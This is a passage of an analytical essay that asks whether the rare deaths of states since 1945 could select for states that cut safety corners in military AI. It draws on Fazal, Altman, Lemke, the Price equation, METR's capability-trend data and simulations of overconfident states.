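Scholars have offered several explanations, and Fazal puts most weight on a norm against conquest, a shared standard that states ought not to take each other's territory. After the First World War, Woodrow Wilson argued for mutual guarantees of territory, though he thought mainly of Europe. The United States emerged from the Second World War much stronger than its allies and helped to write the norm into the UN Charter. Newly independent states put similar commitments into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. Some states obey the norm because they don't want more land, and others because they find conquest unthinkable, value stability or fear punishment.

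American power is hard to separate from this norm, since the United States did much of the enforcing. In *State Death*, Fazal treats the two as parts of one explanation and concludes that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. The other possible explanations are nuclear weapons, which gave the great powers a reason to avoid war with each other, and trade, which lets a country buy what it once had to seize.

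We cannot use the date of the decline to choose between these explanations, because nearly all of this changed within a few years of 1945. The explanations differ more in their other implications.

Dozens of weak states in Africa, Asia and Latin America have survived without a nuclear ally, which would be unexpected if nuclear weapons explained the decline in state deaths. If trade explained it, the decline should have been gradual, and states whose wealth a conqueror can pump out of the ground should have stayed in danger. The invasion of Kuwait fits that prediction, but most small oil states have never been invaded. If protection by the United States explains the decline, states should be safest where the US government cares most about the outcome, and they should become less safe as its commitment weakens, which the present decade may show.

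If there is a norm against taking land, violators should try to look compliant, and states with nothing at stake should object. Both happen. In a 2014 interview with E-International Relations, Tanisha Fazal points out that the Russian soldiers who seized Crimea had removed the insignia from their uniforms, which makes sense only if appearances matter. Shortly before the invasion of 2022, Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council that African states had settled for the borders they inherited, even though they were not satisfied with them. The norm should also have reduced small seizures along with large ones, but the evidence suggests it has not.

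### Small seizures

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, assembled new data on attempts to take territory by force. Attempts to conquer entire states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Seizures of small areas with few inhabitants and no garrison have not declined. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, but now they more often seize a small piece and try to avoid a war over it, a strategy called the fait accompli.

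Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war but remain willing to revise borders when the risk of war is low. In his view, the decline of war explains the change in conquest, and most of the evidence that the norm against conquest reduced either one does not hold up against the new data. If he is right, the damage a war would cause protects surviving states more than respect for the norm does, and they are safe only until someone finds a way to take a whole country with little fighting.

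Small seizures also show what a state typically loses in a contest today. Losing an island or a strip of border may leave it poorer and angrier, but its government and armed forces carry on. A careful state that failed to guard such a place would be harmed by its caution but would still exist.

Secure borders have even kept badly run states alive. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who has shown that fixed borders free the rulers of weak states from having to defend those borders. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because his country did not need a strong army to survive. When states died more often, a neighbour might have exploited such neglect. Zaire survived despite it, which makes it a strong example of competition failing to enforce military competence.

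### States without recognition

All the rates so far cover only recognised states. The political scientist Douglas Lemke argues in *How States Die* (2025) that this leaves out many state deaths. He adds what he calls territorial contenders, which are organisations that control territory without recognition from other states, such as Somaliland or a rebel army that keeps the government out of a region. His data on them go back to 1810.

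In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke finds that death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for sovereign states. This conflicts with the usual account, because a norm among sovereign states should protect its own members first. He attributes the anomaly to his sample, which covers only the developing world and does not reproduce the established finding about sovereign states.

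That would make sense if the old death rate was largely European. The unifications of Italy and Germany and the conquests of 1938 to 1941 eliminated many recognised states in Europe, while much of Africa and Asia consisted of colonies, which were not on the list and so could not be counted as state deaths. A sample without Europe has few early deaths of recognised states, so its death rate had little room to fall. The finding is therefore a good reason to doubt that a worldwide norm protected weak states everywhere. It does less to weaken the comparison of death rates when applied to military AI, because many of the states best placed to build such systems are among the developed countries that the chapter leaves out.

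Lemke also defines state death more broadly than Fazal does. Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, calls the definition unconventional because it includes cases where a territorial contender replaces a government. Under this definition, a victorious rebel army ends one state and founds another in the same place. Gleditsch thinks this may be reasonable, but asks why other regime changes should not count as well. The broader definition has some merit for the claim about safety-cutting, since a new regime may abandon the old one's military habits. But such deaths support the idea of enforcement by foreign rivals only if those rivals caused them, and many civil wars have other causes.

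### Ukraine and the return of conquest

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was the first attempt to take over an entire recognised state since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Fazal guessed in the interview with E-International Relations that the West would respond much more strongly if Russia tried to take all of Ukraine. The West did respond much more strongly, with heavy sanctions and a large supply of weapons, but no coalition sent armies to fight Russia as one had against Iraq. Fazal notes that Russia is far more powerful than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons, which discourage wars between great powers, can thus also protect a great power while it attacks another state.

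Ukraine is still alive by her definition. Russia holds about a fifth of its land, but the government in Kyiv conducts its own foreign policy and would continue to do so after a settlement that gave up Crimea and the Donbas. In December 2025, with talks on such a settlement under way, CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found it unclear whether they would lead to an agreement and warned that a lopsided one would suppress Ukraine's future sovereignty. The hardest case to classify would be a treaty that let Moscow veto Ukraine's alliances, because it might leave the country on the map but take away part of the control over foreign policy whose loss defines state death.

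By March 2025 Fazal was more pessimistic. Her essay *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the norm a crumbling pillar of the postwar order and warns that other powers may be tempted if Russia keeps Ukrainian territory, especially if the transfer is internationally recognized. *Ukraine Today*, a longer text with the same opening that Vandenbroeck posted, predicts that attempts to take whole countries will remain rare for now, while attempts to take smaller areas will become more common. Its examples include Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, which met little protest, and Venezuela's claim to a large part of Guyana. Nagorno-Karabakh had governed itself for three decades without recognition. Its end would count as a state death in Lemke's data but is not on the standard list.

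Vandenbroeck sees worrying signs in Washington. Donald Trump had spoken of acquiring Greenland and making Canada the 51st state, and had refused to rule out force. If states survived because of American commitment, this is the shift in preferences that *State Death* warned of. Vandenbroeck suggests that China might take over part of the enforcement after settling its own claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea.

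Fazal and Altman agree that conquest is likely to take the form of small seizures, but they disagree about where these lead. Fazal argues that they weaken the rule, so that whole states become targets later. Altman argues that challengers make small seizures instead of fighting large wars, so many more seizures need not mean any more dead states. Crimea followed by the march on Kyiv looks like Fazal's sequence, but it is only one case, and the march failed. Evidence on whether states that lose some territory tend to lose the rest would help decide between the two views.

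### The rates side by side

| Population and period | What counts as a death | Share lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| New US establishments, first ten years | Closure | about 10% |
| Listed North American companies, 1950–2009 | Any exit, including takeover | about 6.7% |
| The same companies | Bankruptcy or liquidation only | about 0.6% |
| States, 1816–1945 | Fazal's average of one every three years | about 0.5% |
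| States, 1946–2025 | Conquest of South Vietnam and Kuwait | 0.017% |
| The same states | Also the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq | 0.033% |
| The same states | Also peaceful mergers and break-ups | about 0.09% |

Listed companies disappear some 200 to 400 times as often as states have died by violence since 1945. At the companies' rate, the world would lose about 13 of its 195 states every year.

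The rows are not quite comparable, because the first covers businesses in their riskiest years, while many states are old. The rates since 1945 are based on so few cases that one more conquest would raise the lowest by half, to 0.025 per cent. Before 1945, a state was about as likely to die in a given year as a listed company is to go outright bankrupt, so Waltz's comparison with the market was less far-fetched for the Europe of 1870 or 1940 than it is today. Since 1945, the rate of state death has been well below the rate for firms, even with the broadest count for states and the narrowest for firms.

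## How fast selection works when deaths are rare

When the overall death rate is low, the death rates of careful and reckless states can differ only a little, and a short formula converts that difference into the number of years selection takes.

### A formula for the reckless share

Let p be the share of states that are reckless, d_c the yearly death rate of careful states and d_r that of reckless ones. In a year, the reckless states that die make up p × d_r of all states, and the careful ones that die make up (1 − p) × d_c. Suppose that new states take the place of the dead and copy the existing mix, so that a share p of the newcomers is reckless. The reckless share then loses p × d_r through deaths and gains p × [p × d_r + (1 − p) × d_c] through newcomers. Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves

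Δp = p(1 − p)(d_c − d_r),

where Δp is the change in p over the year. If nobody replaces the dead, the mix among the survivors shifts by almost the same amount.

The factor p(1 − p) measures variation. It is largest, at 0.25, when the two kinds of state are equally common. It falls to 0.09 when 90 per cent of states are reckless, so the same gap changes the mix only about a third as fast.

A constant gap d_c − d_r multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by roughly the same factor every year. Going from 50 to 90 per cent reckless raises the odds from 1 to 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the change takes about 2.2/(d_c − d_r) years.

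### Firms and states with the same handicap

We assume for now that careful players die twice as often as reckless ones, which we can test only against the history of dead states. If 10 per cent of careful firms and 5 per cent of reckless firms disappear each year, the average in an evenly split population is 7.5 per cent, close to the 6.7 per cent for listed North American companies. The gap between the two rates is 0.05, so selection takes 2.2/0.05 = 44 years, about the length of a working life.

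For states, suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. The gap is then 0.0005, and the same change takes about 4,400 years. With 200 states, one dies about every seven years, and the number of reckless states grows at first by one every forty years.

These figures were chosen to favour fast selection. Their average death rate of 0.075 per cent a year is more than four times the rate at which conquest has eliminated states since 1945, which is 0.017 per cent. At that measured rate, with careful states still dying twice as often, the change takes about 20,000 years. Only the broadest count of state deaths since 1945 gives a shorter time than these figures do, and the difference is slight.

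| Population | Careful players lost per year | Reckless players lost per year | Years from 50% to 90% reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10% | 5% | 44 |
| States, average rate of 1816–1945 | 0.68% | 0.34% | 650 |
| States, broadest count since 1945 | 0.12% | 0.06% | 3,600 |
| States, generous case | 0.1% | 0.05% | 4,400 |
| States, conquest of South Vietnam and Kuwait only | 0.022% | 0.011% | 20,000 |

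A twofold difference may be too small, but at the measured rate selection would still take 6,600 years even if reckless states never died and every conquest since 1945 had removed a careful one. The assumption about newcomers may also favor careful states too much, because a reckless conqueror could install a government that also cuts safety. If a reckless state replaced every dead one, the generous case would fall from 4,400 years to about 1,600.

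Elimination could make reckless states predominate within ten years only if the annual death rate of careful states were about 22 percentage points higher than that of reckless states. In 1940, the worst year on record, eight of roughly 65 states died. If all eight had been careful, and careful states had made up half the total, about a quarter of the careful states would have died that year. Selection on the timescale of a technology race would need about nine such years in a row.

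### Where the formula sits in the Price equation

The formula leaves out everything except death and replacement. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows what is missing. It splits any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change within the bearers of the trait:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is the trait, which equals 1 for a reckless state and 0 for a careful one, so its average z̄ is p. A state's fitness, w, is the number of states descended from it a year later, including the state itself if it survives, and w̄ is average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which measures how much they vary together. In the last term, Δz is the change in trait between a state and its successors, and E is the average over all states.

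A careful state has an expected fitness of 1 − d_c + m and a reckless one 1 − d_r + m, where m is the average number of newcomers that copy it. Both have the same m because newcomers copy the existing mix, and average fitness is 1 because newcomers exactly replace the dead. For a trait that is either 0 or 1, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness between the two types, and since m cancels, this equals p(1 − p)(d_c − d_r). The formula is therefore the covariance term, with the last term set to zero. Copying between living states, which let recklessness spread in the race models without any deaths, belongs to the last term if each state counts as its own successor.

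The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that covariance is easy to confuse with correlation. If every careful state had a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the year and every reckless state had a 99.95 per cent chance, recklessness would correlate perfectly with the chance of survival. But the covariance would be tiny, because the chances differ by only 0.05 percentage points.

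Selection also depends only on relative success. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction but becomes no more common, because it helps every other gene equally. Similarly, a careful state whose restraint averts a ruinous war gains no advantage over a rival that the war would also have ruined. An AI accident that destroyed careful and reckless states alike would not select against recklessness either.

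### Weak selection and slow selection

Selection is weak when a trait gives only a small relative advantage, and slow when few players die. In the worked cases, selection is equally strong among firms and states because careful players die twice as often as reckless ones in both. Each population goes from 50 to 90 per cent reckless after about 2.8 deaths for every place in it, or about 560 deaths for 200 states. That many deaths per place takes 44 years among firms and 4,400 years among states.

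Suppose now that 10 per cent of careful firms and 9 per cent of reckless ones disappear each year. Selection this weak needs about 20 deaths for every place, but it takes only 220 years, a twentieth of the time that strong selection takes among states.

If conquest became common again, strong but slow selection would speed up at once, because the advantage already exists and only needs more deaths to take effect. Weak selection would speed up too, but luck could still easily overturn it. In the race models, β likewise sets the strength of selection in each comparison between players, while the frequency of comparisons sets its speed. Han's 2019 model does not assign calendar time to a comparison, so its results cannot show how many years a takeover needs.

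### Luck among few players

The formula gives an average, which predicts the outcome better in a large population than in a small one. Among 200 states, half of them reckless, seven or eight die in fifty years at the generous death rates. The number of reckless states rises by little more than one on average, but the typical deviation from that average is about two. In roughly a third of such fifty-year periods, the number would not rise at all, even though careful states die twice as often. An observer who saw it rise by two, or fall by one, could not tell whether selection or drift had caused the change.

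Far fewer than 200 states are likely to build advanced military AI. If there are ten, five careful and five reckless, the generous rates produce one death in about 130 years. Given unlimited time, the reckless strategy would have a 97 per cent chance of being the only one left. But if careful states died only 10 per cent more often than reckless ones, the chance would be 62 per cent, not far from even.

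Luck matters most when only one player follows a strategy. Yudkowsky cites the standard result that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, because accidents usually remove it while few individuals carry it.

### Governments that change their minds

All these calculations assume that a state keeps its policy until it dies. Suppose instead that each year 5 per cent of careful governments turn reckless and 5 per cent of reckless ones turn careful, so a state changes policy about once in twenty years. Among 200 states, that is ten changes a year, or about 67 for every death in the generous case.

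These changes belong to the last term of the Price equation. If a share u of careful governments turns reckless each year and a share v of reckless ones turns careful, these switches add very nearly (1 − p)u − pv to the yearly change in the reckless share p, because so few states die. With u and v both at 5 per cent, the reckless share settles at 50.1 per cent. Elimination has a visible effect among firms that switch just as often, and their reckless share settles at about 62 per cent.

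Safety policy would have to be extraordinarily stable for deaths among states to matter. Even if each state changed its policy only once in a thousand years, which is longer than any ministry has kept its methods, the share of reckless states would level off at about 56 per cent.

A small imbalance in the switching affects the mix of careful and reckless states much more than the deaths do. If 5 per cent of careful governments turn reckless each year but only 4 per cent of reckless ones turn back, the reckless share also settles at about 56 per cent, and it gets halfway there in eight years. An imbalance can come from fear of a rival or the memory of an accident.

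### What new states bring with them

The share of reckless states may be different among new states than among existing ones. Since 1945, about 130 states have joined the 65 or so that existed, mostly through decolonisation, and far fewer have died. If half of the original 65 and four-fifths of the new states were reckless, the reckless share would have risen from 50 to 70 per cent. If only a fifth of the new states were reckless, it would have fallen to 30 per cent. Over the same 80 years, the generous death rates would have changed the reckless share by one percentage point.

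The practices new states adopt can therefore matter about twenty times as much as which states die. A new state often takes its army's first manuals, instructors and equipment from its former ruler or a foreign patron, and a patron with many clients could spread its own practices widely. This need not favour recklessness, because a careful patron can spread its practices in the same way.

Few new states form now, and the latest to join the United Nations was South Sudan in 2011. But even an old state is new to military AI when it buys its first autonomous weapons. It may adopt its supplier's testing habits along with the weapons, and many states have yet to make that first purchase.

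### Clans in New Guinea

The closest precedent for this arithmetic comes from anthropology. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson asked whether customs that benefit a group can spread because groups with them outlast groups without them. This requires groups to disappear fairly often, so the researchers collected records of group extinction in New Guinea.

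One of their strongest cases was the Mae Enga, a highland people the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt had studied. Peter Turchin recounts in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that Meggitt estimated 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes, and that 18 per cent of clans went extinct in a 25-year generation. That extinction rate is about 0.8 per cent a year, ten times the average in the generous case for states and nearly fifty times the rate of conquest since 1945.

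Even so, Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. The formula gives a similar order of magnitude. If clans without the custom died out twice as often as clans with it, the share with the custom would rise from 50 to 90 per cent in about 400 years.

The analogy is imperfect because members of a defeated clan often survived and took refuge with relatives in other clans. They could carry their customs with them, which weakens elimination, and something similar may happen when a conqueror absorbs a defeated state's engineers and officers. But customs about marriage or ritual can last for centuries, while the way an army tests its software can change within a few years. Elimination was therefore still slow in New Guinea even though conditions there suited it much better than the modern state system does, with far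 more group deaths and probably more durable traits.

### Why companies do not evolve as organisms do

Firms die often enough to make selection quick by these standards, but Yudkowsky argues that they do not evolve in the biological sense. They compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely because a company's character depends heavily on its leading officers, who cannot be copied. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection cannot build on more than four generations of results. In his example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread, which is possible because DNA is copied almost without error.

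He accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies and leaves the survivors looking better on average. Stars that explode soon after they form are likewise missing from the night sky, but the stars that last do not pass on their longevity. Adaptations with many interlocking parts need selection that accumulates over many rounds. He argues that people design such features in companies, and that bankruptcy adds only "a handful of additional bits" of information.

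A reader commented on the essay that a single step of selection can still have large effects. If one self-copying machine among many lost the part that switches copying off, its descendants could take over without evolving anything complex.

The reply matters here because cutting safety is a simple trait, which a government can acquire without many generations of selection. In Yudkowsky's units, raising the reckless share from 50 to 90 per cent takes less than one bit, and he allows that bankruptcy could supply a few. His argument is therefore strong against the idea that competition would gradually perfect a ruthless type of state, but weaker against the idea that it could weed out the careful ones. Weeding them out would also require new members to arrive often and make up a large part of the population, another condition on his list, which firms meet but states do not.

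### What decides the trait instead

When elimination is too slow to matter, other causes decide how common caution is, and they may make it more or less common. Slow selection therefore does not protect careful states. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point about cultures in *Our Big Oops*. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures under constant pressure from war, famine and disease, and neighbours quickly replaced any culture whose norms no longer helped it survive. Today "cultures hardly ever die anymore", and he fears that their norms are drifting away from whatever helps a society to last.

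Part of this movement is random, and only that part is drift in the biologists' sense. Hanson expects another part to be predictable, as people slide back towards natural tendencies that culture once restrained, such as laziness and a preference for the present over the future.

A preference for the present would favour cutting back on safety, since testing takes time now and prevents accidents later. An army that learned in frequent wars that faulty weapons kill their own users might let its weapons testing lapse after decades of peace. But peace could also let a test office become stricter than any army at war would tolerate, so a low rate of state death is compatible with either lax or strict testing.

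Hanson is writing about broad norms rather than defence ministries, and his claim that one elite culture now dominates the world is disputable. If the claim did hold for armed forces, selection would have little variation to act on.

He considers differences in birth rates the main selection pressure left on cultures, and expects it to take centuries. The nearest equivalent for states is economic growth, which changes their weight in the world even when none of them die. If the economies of reckless states grew one percentage point a year faster than those of careful states, their share of the two groups' combined output would rise from 50 to 90 per cent in about 220 years. Elimination at present death rates would be far slower. However, nobody has shown that skipping weapons tests makes an economy grow.

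### The pace of AI

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks they complete. It gives a system software and research tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If it doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year.

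In the generous case, one of 200 states dies about every seven years. That interval is long enough for 12 doublings at the slowest of these rates and 27 at the fastest.

The measure has known weaknesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, though the task lengths for individual systems were much less certain. Doublings also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

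A more basic objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI data that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

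These doubts concern how fast AI is improving, but the comparison with state elimination would hold even if the estimates were far off. If progress were ten times slower than METR's middle estimate, with one doubling every three and a half years, there would still be nearly two doublings between state deaths. Armed forces also adopt technology more slowly than laboratories develop it, but a delay of five or ten years makes little difference on a scale of thousands of years.

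The rapid development of AI also undermines retention, because the trait keeps changing. Skipping the tests for a drone's targeting software in 2026 is a different practice, with different dangers, from skipping them for a system that plans a military campaign in 2033. If a state died in 2033 because it had tested too long, its death would be evidence about weapons that its rivals might already have replaced.

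## Which states die, and whether recklessness helps them survive

The estimates of how long elimination would take rested on the assumption that careful states die twice as often as reckless ones. The history of dead states gives some idea of whether that is realistic.

### The states at greatest risk

In her 2004 article, Fazal compared several explanations of state death using event history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. A state enters the data once for every year it exists, and the analysis estimates how its risk of dying that year depends on its characteristics. According to unsigned study notes on Fazal's article, the data run from 1816 to 1992 and the model is the standard one devised by the statistician David Cox:

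yearly risk = baseline risk × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Each x is a characteristic, such as having an ally, that multiplies the risk by e^b. Fazal's variables were a state's power, its alliances, whether the year fell after 1945, and whether the state was a buffer between two rivals.

Buffer states were significantly more likely to die. The study notes give a factor of about 2.4 for violent deaths, though such notes are only a rough guide. If other states died at 0.4 per cent a year, a little below the average before 1945, buffers would die at 0.96 per cent. Over fifty years, 38 per cent of buffers would disappear, compared with 18 per cent of other states.

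According to Fazal, buffer states are in danger because neither rival can convince the other that it will leave the buffer alone. Each fears that the other will take the buffer and gain strength and a better position, so each has a reason to move first. A buffer state's own efforts may do little to save it, as in the partitions of Poland, one of her case studies. Poland allied with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a reforming constitution in 1791. Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia joined in the second partition instead of helping its ally, and by 1795 Poland had ceased to exist as a state.

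Power, however, was only weakly linked to survival. This fits poorly with Waltz's expectation that states survive by building up their strength and finding allies. According to the notes, alliances made no clear difference either. One possible reason is that states in danger are the most eager to form them, so the protection and the danger cancel out in the data.

Lemke, whose data include territories without diplomatic recognition, also finds that a state's strength is unrelated to whether it dies, and that states that win conflicts do not live longer. Defeat does raise the risk of death, as Gleditsch notes in his comments on the book. These findings are compatible, because a state that wins a war may be no safer than one that stayed out of it.

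Lemke's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) strongly supports the finding that buffer states die more often than others, and adds that they lose more wars, which accounts for part of their higher death rate. It does not support the rival explanation in Valeriano and Van Benthuysen's *When States Die* (2012), which found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. If disputes were the main cause of death, selection could act on how states behave, because a government has some choice about whether to press a claim to land, while it has almost no choice about where its country lies.

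### Deaths that do not select for conduct

When a state dies because of its location, its good and bad habits disappear with it. If reckless states are as common among buffer states as among other states, even many conquests of buffer states leave the proportions of careful and reckless states unchanged.

Careful states may not be equally common among buffers and other states. Suppose that 50 of 100 states are careful, including 14 of the 20 buffers but only 36 of the 80 others. At the death rates in the example above, the careful share falls from 50 to 49 per cent over fifty years, even though caution makes no state more likely to die. Geneticists call this effect hitchhiking when a neutral gene becomes more or less common because it is associated with a gene that affects survival or reproduction. But a state between two rivals may well be under more pressure than others to rush its weapons.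 If that pressure made most buffers reckless, their deaths would make recklessness rarer, and an observer might wrongly conclude that recklessness had killed them.

Some buffer states survive, perhaps because of their conduct, but the legal scholar John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, doubts that conduct explains much about which states fell in the Second World War. Germany conquered Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden, and Setear asks whether the Swiss and Swedes had conducted their foreign policies so much more skilfully. France also fell, even though it was a great power.

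No one has systematically recorded how much states cut corners on safety, so the effect on their survival is unmeasured. A researcher would need to know, for every state and year, how long the armed forces tested their equipment and how often they fielded it before finishing the trials. Procurement archives might provide this for a few large countries in the twentieth century, but it is hard to say what the variable would mean for Sardinia in 1850.

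Better data would help less than one might hope because, in a survival model, the uncertainty about the effect of a trait that half of all states share depends almost entirely on the number of deaths. The standard error of b is roughly 2 divided by the square root of that number. Fazal's two counts of violent deaths, 35 and 50, give standard errors of 0.34 and 0.28. A trait would then have to multiply the risk of death by about 1.9 or 1.7, respectively, for the result to be statistically significant. So the twofold difference assumed earlier is close to the smallest that could be detected from two centuries of state deaths, and almost nothing could be learned from the handful of violent deaths since 1945.

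The weak link between power and survival is the closest thing to indirect evidence on whether recklessness helps states survive. Cutting safety is supposed to help a state by making it stronger than its rivals sooner. If large differences in power hardly affect the risk of state death, the smaller advantage from skipping some safety tests should affect it even less. However, the usual index of power counts people, steel, energy, soldiers and military spending, but not the quality of weapons, which is what an AI race is mostly about.

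### Does folly get punished?

Even without measurements, one can ask whether any effect of recklessness would help or hurt a state's survival. International relations scholars have argued for decades about whether competition punishes or rewards "reckless" states, but they mean states with a strategically foolish, usually overambitious, foreign policy.

Waltz thought that reckless states bring about their own defeat. As a state gains power, others feel threatened and arm themselves or combine against it, which he called balancing. The would-be conqueror ends up weaker than if it had not tried to expand. He wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure". Mearsheimer collects several passages in which Waltz makes this argument, including his remark that war may have been profitable before 1789 but has seldom been so since. In Waltz's view, a sensible state therefore seeks only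 an appropriate amount of power.

Mearsheimer bases his reply on Waltz's own assumptions. Waltz believes that states often act foolishly, so the other states that have to punish folly will be prone to it too. Some of them will misread the threat, respond too late or side with the aggressor for a share of the gains.

Mearsheimer gives two main examples of great powers failing to balance against an aggressor. Between 1862 and 1870 they failed to stop Prussia, which won three wars and emerged as a united Germany. In the 1930s Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance against Hitler, who then conquered much of Europe. A coalition eventually defeated Germany, but Mearsheimer denies that this was inevitable. He argues that Germany came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war in the autumn of 1941, and that Hitler would still have controlled much of the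 continent if he had never invaded the Soviet Union. Mearsheimer also cites Stephen Van Evera, who lists Rome, the Ch'in dynasty in China, and the United States in the western hemisphere as powers that achieved dominance because no effective coalition formed.

The Prussian case shows that balancing can fail, but not that recklessness helps states, since Mearsheimer himself regards Bismarck's wars as good strategy. The case of 1941 is better evidence, because a gamble that nearly succeeded gives recklessness some support even though it ended in ruin. How much support depends on the odds, which historians dispute. The attack on the Soviet Union was also the most reckless part of Hitler's policy, so it is odd to defend the policy's prospects by imagining that he had left it out.

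Little of this applies to cutting safety measures. Neighbours form a coalition against a state that threatens their territory, and they can see its armies move. They may never find out that it skipped half the trials of a targeting system, and they might welcome the news if they did. The penalty for skipping trials is that the weapon may fail in battle or hit the wrong target. This penalty is more dependable than balancing in that nobody has to organise it, but it also depends on luck, as in the race models.

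### Overconfident states in a simulation

The most direct argument that boldness benefits states is in *Fortune Favours the Bold* by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011). They wanted to know why overconfidence is so common among people who start wars when it seems to do them so much harm. To find out, they simulated a world of 900 provinces on a square grid, initially divided among 50 states.

Every state has resources R and a confidence factor α. It estimates its own resources as α × R, but estimates its neighbours' resources correctly. A state with 80 units and an α of 1.5 thinks it has 120, and will attack a neighbour with 100. The computer then settles the war using the true figures, so the attacker will probably lose. The starting values of α vary widely around a median of 1, so the population as a whole starts out unbiased.

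In each round, every state collects one unit from each of its provinces and works out its chance of beating each neighbour. It attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, if that chance exceeds a threshold, normally 50 per cent. It divides its resources among all its wars, including those that others started. The winner of a war takes one province from the loser. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent and inherit its α.

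Across 200 runs, the median confidence factor of the surviving states settled well above 1. This is surprising because overconfident states fight all the wars that an unbiased state would, plus extra ones against stronger opponents. In one typical run, the states that came to dominate overestimated their resources about fourfold. Most runs ended with a single state controlling the whole map. The most successful states were moderately overconfident, and extremely overconfident states did worse.

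Johnson and colleagues give three reasons for this. First, fighting more often gives a state more chances to expand. Many such states overreach and disappear, but a few win several wars in a row, and their larger territory then makes the next victory easier. Second, bold states tend to attack the weakest neighbour at the same time as others do, so the victim has to split its defences. Third, if states attack only when they see an overwhelming advantage, unbiased states pass up wars they would probably have won, while overconfident states fight them.

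The last effect reversed when Johnson and colleagues set the threshold below 50 per cent, so that states attacked even at poor odds. Underconfident states then did best, and the simulated world became unusually peaceful. The model also left out defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge would protect weak states and reduce the advantage of bold ones. They distinguish overconfidence from a taste for risk, because their overconfident states attack only when they expect to win.

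Conquest is rare today, unlike in the simulation, where it is routine and states die until hardly any remain. According to historical studies that the paper cites, countries that started wars since 1945 have lost most of them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may have spread among states in the past and persisted after it stopped being useful.

Cutting safety can still lead a government to overestimate its own forces, which is what an α above 1 represents, because one purpose of testing is to find out how good a weapon is. A government that skips the tests is more likely to make this mistake. But in the simulation α changes only the decision to fight, while skipping tests also changes R itself, raising it if the weapon arrives early and works and lowering it if the weapon fails. The result therefore covers the effect of a false belief on a state, but not the effect of a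 faulty weapon.

### Fitness as influence

Comparing death rates also leaves out reproduction. Biologists define fitness as the propensity to reproduce as well as to survive, and Rendall argues that Alchian and Waltz borrowed the idea of survival from biology but forgot about reproduction. States reproduce their traits mainly when other states imitate them. A trait's influence on world politics also depends on the size of the states that have it, much as a few giant retailers shape a market with far more corner shops.

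Rendall defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. By this measure, the safest course may not be the fittest. Sweden gave up competing as a great power and enjoyed three centuries of relative peace. Prussia kept competing and rose to dominate Germany, which then lost two world wars and was partitioned. Sweden is the better model for survival, but Prussia did far more to shape Europe. So selection among the great powers should favour states whose institutions and beliefs push them to expand, whether or not their leaders consciously want influence.

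He also allows for traits that work in the short run and fail later. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan to mobilise in the 1930s, then turned so many countries against them that they lost everything they had gained. Nationalism multiplied French power under Napoleon, but Germany copied it and overtook France, so the trait spread even though the state that introduced it lost its lead.

Rendall does not count influence gained by luck as fitness. This keeps his argument from being circular, since states are not fit merely because they are influential, but it also makes his claim harder to prove. He compares great-power politics to a casino where nobody reaches the top table without staking a lot, and he grants that most of the gamblers leave with empty pockets. The comparison shows that the players at the top are bold, but expected influence also depends on the gamblers who lose.

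In a hypothetical system of 100 states, each starts with 10 units of influence. Fifty are cautious and stay at 10. The other fifty are bold; five of them rise to 60 and forty-five fall to 4. The leading powers are now all bold, but bold states average only 9.6 units, so boldness has lowered expected influence. A historian who studied only the great powers would have concluded the opposite. Rendall's examples come mostly from states that reached the top at some point, but the calculation should also include bold states that failed, such as Paraguay.

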